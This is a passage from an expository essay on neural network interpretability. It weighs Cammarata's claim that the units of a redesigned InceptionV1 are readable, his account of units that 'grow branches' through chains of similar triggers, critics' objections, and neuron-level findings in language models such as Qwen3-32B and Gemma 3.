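When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the units in its last hidden layer. Cammarata puts the share of easily interpreted units at 99–100% in his redesigned version, which has the same size and training data but newer architectural features. He thinks the old design put more into the later layers than they could organize, and that weak visualization tools made the result look worse than it was.

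Leiphone reports that the new tools also made many more of the old network's units readable, but Cammarata still finds its deep layers messy when he retrains the original design. Readability therefore seems to depend on both the architecture and the tools. If so, the pictures of InceptionV1's late layers in *Feature Visualization* were confusing partly because the network itself was confusing.

"Readable" is also a weaker claim than "monosemantic". Leiphone explains that Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that the network has a coherent organization people can follow, not that each neuron has only one job. The 99–100% figure can't be compared with the 31% of units that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic, because a unit with two related jobs could count as readable in one study and polysemantic in the other.

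### Units that grow branches

Cammarata calls most of the remaining mixtures recursive generalization. A unit begins by responding to one thing, extends to something similar, and then extends again from there. Leiphone gives the example of a unit that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends separately to other yellow things, to round things, and to other things that appear in a field of flowers, including dogs, and eventually it responds to broccoli. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

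This defence differs from the one for 4e:55, where Cammarata says that a single shape runs through all the triggers. Here the ends of the chain may share nothing, so a unit that responds to rapeseed and broccoli could meet all three premises and count as polysemantic. But he disputes that the grouping is arbitrary. This matters because a researcher who knows how a unit developed may be able to make sense of it without unpacking the whole layer.

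A patient enough person can connect any two triggers through a chain of similarities. Unit 22's turtles, for example, have round shells, wheels are also round, and trucks have wheels. A chain that someone constructs afterwards is therefore weak evidence. Copies of the network saved during training are better evidence because they can show whether the intermediate triggers appeared first. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable units he could find, and saw them spread into what he calls reasonable, adjacent territory. We still need to know how often equally short chains would connect triggers picked at random from two different units.

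Counting how often triggers appear together would also help. If superposition explains a mixture, the features that share the unit should appear together less often than they would by chance. In many cases, neighbouring links in one of Cammarata's chains, such as flowers and the dogs that run through them, should appear together more often than they would by chance.

### What the critics dispute

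Readers online were enthusiastic about the essay, but several well-known researchers were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes some of their reactions, which *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture.

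Potts questions the strength of the evidence, and this objection has some force while the case for the V rests on people's interpretations of pictures. Hilton and Nanda doubt how much would follow even if Cammarata were right. None of these critics argues that 4e:55 really does detect cats and cars.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 99% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone could know what each of 1,000 units responds to without knowing how any of the 499,500 pairs, or any larger groups, interact. Cammarata has conceded part of this, saying that the news is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

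Nanda's verdict also fits a position he held before the essay appeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and seven colleagues wrote that their team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving particular safety problems directly. A group with that aim would welcome a tidier account of the units, but would judge its value by what someone can do with it.

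### Evidence from language models

Much of this argument is about language models, whose neurons are a separate matter from a V in an image network. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron added "John" both when the text was about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it was about the writer of the fourth Gospel, so unrelated inputs can lead to a single output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this kind of compression probably occurs in the running total that passes between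 layers, not in the neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found a less encouraging result. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.
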